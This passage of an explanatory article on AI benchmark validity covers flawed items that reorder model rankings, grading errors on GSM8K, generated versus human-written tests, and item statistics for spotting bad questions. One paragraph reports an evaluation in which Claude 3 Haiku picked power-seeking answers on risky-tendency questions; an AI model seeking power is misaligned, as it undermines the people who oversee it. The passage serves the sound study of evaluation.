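| Middling pair, weaker model | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Leading pair, better model | 98% | 10% | 93.6% |
| Leading pair, weaker model | 96% | 60% | 94.2% |

The flaws narrow the gap between the middling models but leave them in the right order. The same flaws reverse the order of the leading models. They also cause 70% of the better leading model's recorded errors, compared with 14% for the better middling model. A developer who tried to learn from the leading model's recorded errors would therefore mostly be studying flaws in the benchmark.

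The weaker model comes out ahead whenever the better model's lead on sound items is smaller than this:

$$\frac{d}{1-d} \times (g_{\text{weaker}} - g_{\text{better}})$$

If 5% of the items are flawed and *g* differs by 50 percentage points, any lead of less than 2.6 points disappears. If 16.4% are flawed, the lowest share consistent with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the limit rises to 9.8 points.

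The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could produce a gain of that size, though this doesn't prove that it did.

A similar reversal happened on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that leading models have nearly mastered. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that about 5% of GSM8K's questions were invalid. After other researchers revised the benchmark, the DeepSeek-R1 model rose from third lowest to second place.

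Sometimes the question and the key are both fine but the scoring software is wrong. For a GSM8K question about the total cost of some popsicles and ice creams, the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", even though the prices in the question have two decimals. A rater who reads only the question and the key will miss this. In one review of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were judged invalid, and about 28 of those had a grading problem.

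### Generated tests compared with human-written ones

If good ratings were enough, a generated test that earned them should work about as well as a human-written test of the same ability. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) checked this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* using two reading benchmarks: CondaQA, which tests whether models understand negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions for the same kind of Wikipedia passages, and edit passages and questions so that the right answer changed.

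Sixteen language researchers compared generated and human-written material without knowing which was which. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. They also preferred the generated questions slightly more often. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated material was simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

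The generated questions were also easier. On DROP, all five tested models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. The comparison was not quite even, because DROP's human writers had to produce questions that an older reading model could not answer, and GPT-4 Turbo did not have to. Gill and colleagues also removed generated questions if fewer than two of three annotators gave the same answer, which probably excluded some of the hardest.

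One paper concludes that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models, because the ranking changed on CondaQA. The strictest CondaQA score counts a question only if a model answers it correctly for all four versions of its passage. On that score, Meta's Llama 3.3 came first of the five models on the human-written set, with 51.2%, and last on the generated set, with 36.4%.

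The study gives strong evidence that good ratings don't guarantee difficulty, but weaker evidence that generated tests change model rankings. The percentages are based on only 43 human-written and 44 generated questions, so each has a standard error of over 7 points. On DROP, where the differences between the two sets were larger and more consistent, the five models ranked in the same order on both by their main scores.

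Human-written and model-written questions can produce even more different results when they test a model's tendencies. In 2022, Anthropic researchers published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions that test for risky tendencies, such as seeking power. People wrote roughly a third, and a language model wrote the rest. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer 25% of the time on the human-written questions about power and 88% of the time on the model-written ones. Yet across the whole set, an LLM judge gave the model-written questions a higher average quality score, 8.1 out of 10 compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones.

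Both parts contained wrong answer keys, missing options and confusing questions, so the human-written questions can't be used to decide which figure is right. When other researchers used a newer model to generate questions on the same topics as the human-written ones, the average gap across all tendencies fell to 2 or 3 points. So the original gap probably came partly from the two sets covering different topics, which raters can't detect when they see one question at a time.

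Other generated tests have ranked models in much the same order as human-written tests. Majurski and Matuszek compared 13 models on questions that people had written about short passages and on multiple-choice questions that a group of models had generated from the same passages. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. For open-ended questions it was 0.61. When a single model wrote the multiple-choice questions, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.92, depending on which model wrote them.

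A language model rewrote most of the human-written questions in this comparison so that they made sense without the passage, and it also supplied the wrong answer options. Majurski and Matuszek tried three models for this step and found little difference in the results, so the rewriting is less likely to explain the high correlation.

The same researchers also generated questions from textbooks to match six subjects of MMLU-Pro, and the two tests ranked models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand, and 111 were well formed and had a correct answer. A test with defects in 7.5% of its questions can still rank models much as a human-written one does, at least when the models differ widely in ability.

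YourBench's rebuilt MMLU subjects gave the same average ranking as the originals, a rank correlation of 1, but this is based on only seven averages. When Shashidhar and colleagues compared the scores of eight models in each of seven subjects, the correlation across these 56 pairs was only 0.30. Averaging can cancel errors in single subjects, so the rebuilt tests may be good enough to compare models overall but not to identify a model's weak subjects. The rebuilt tests were also harder than the originals, unlike the generated questions in Gill and colleagues' study, so generated items aren't inherently easier.

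High rank correlations are easiest to get when models differ greatly in ability. Majurski and Matuszek's models ranged from one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to leading commercial systems, and even a crude test can put such models in roughly the right order. Benchmark users often want to compare two leading models a few points apart, and a high correlation across the whole range is weak evidence that a benchmark can do this.

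### Evidence from models' answers

Models' answers can reveal faults that raters overlook. A common check is the item–rest correlation, which measures whether the models that get an item right also do well on the other items:

$$r_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(X_j, R_j)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_{R_j}}$$

*X<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if a model answers item *j* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *R<sub>j</sub>* is the model's score on all the other items. The σ terms are the standard deviations of *X<sub>j</sub>* and *R<sub>j</sub>*.

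Suppose ten models score 50%, 55% and so on up to 95% on the other items. If only the five best models get an item right, the correlation between getting it right and the score on the other items is 0.87. If the item's answer key is wrong and only the three worst models choose the keyed answer, the correlation is −0.80.

We expect a positive value if we assume that one ability drives all the answers, that a model with more of it is more likely to get each item right, and that nothing else links the answers. The chances of success on any two items then rise together as ability increases, so the items' covariance can't be negative. An item's covariance with *R<sub>j</sub>* is the sum of its covariances with all the other items, so it can't be negative either. A clearly negative value means that one of the assumptions is wrong, and a flawed item is a likely cause.

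For example, an item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks in slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. The item is meant to test whether a model avoids a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better than models that understood the request.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* used a related statistic, based on correlations between pairs of items, to choose the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 42 of the 50 chosen from a benchmark (84%), so the method can save experts much reading.

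The method needs answers from many different models. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes. Few builders can run that many on a new benchmark before publishing it.

A low or negative correlation with the rest of the benchmark doesn't prove that an item is bad. If a benchmark combines several abilities, a sound item may test one that the strongest models lack. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) stresses that each statistic defines a bad item differently. Some compare an item with other individual items or with the total score, some measure the effect of removing it, and others fit a statistical model of ability. Each can mislead when its assumptions fail, as they often do on benchmarks that mix different types of question.

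Good item statistics also can't show that a benchmark measures the intended ability. If every question in a supposed reasoning test instead tests memory, models with good memories will do well on all of them and the correlations will be high.

Reading models' wrong answers can help identify which ability a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether models fail because they lack the intended ability or for some other reason. GSM8K, for example, requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning. If most errors on such a test come from misread questions, the score is a poor measure of reasoning, even if every item is sound.

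The builder can also compare the scores with those on other tests. Scores on a new maths benchmark should correlate strongly with scores on trusted maths benchmarks, which psychologists call convergent evidence. But strong models tend to do better at almost everything, so the scores might correlate just as strongly with those on a history test. The builder therefore also needs discriminant evidence, a clearly weaker correlation with tests of other abilities.

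*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the goal is a reliable estimate of a model's capability, not a reliable benchmark, and that combining many imperfect benchmarks should improve the estimate. This works to the extent that the benchmarks' errors are independent. If ten benchmarks draw on the same web pages, and a model has memorized those pages, averaging the scores does not remove the model's advantage.
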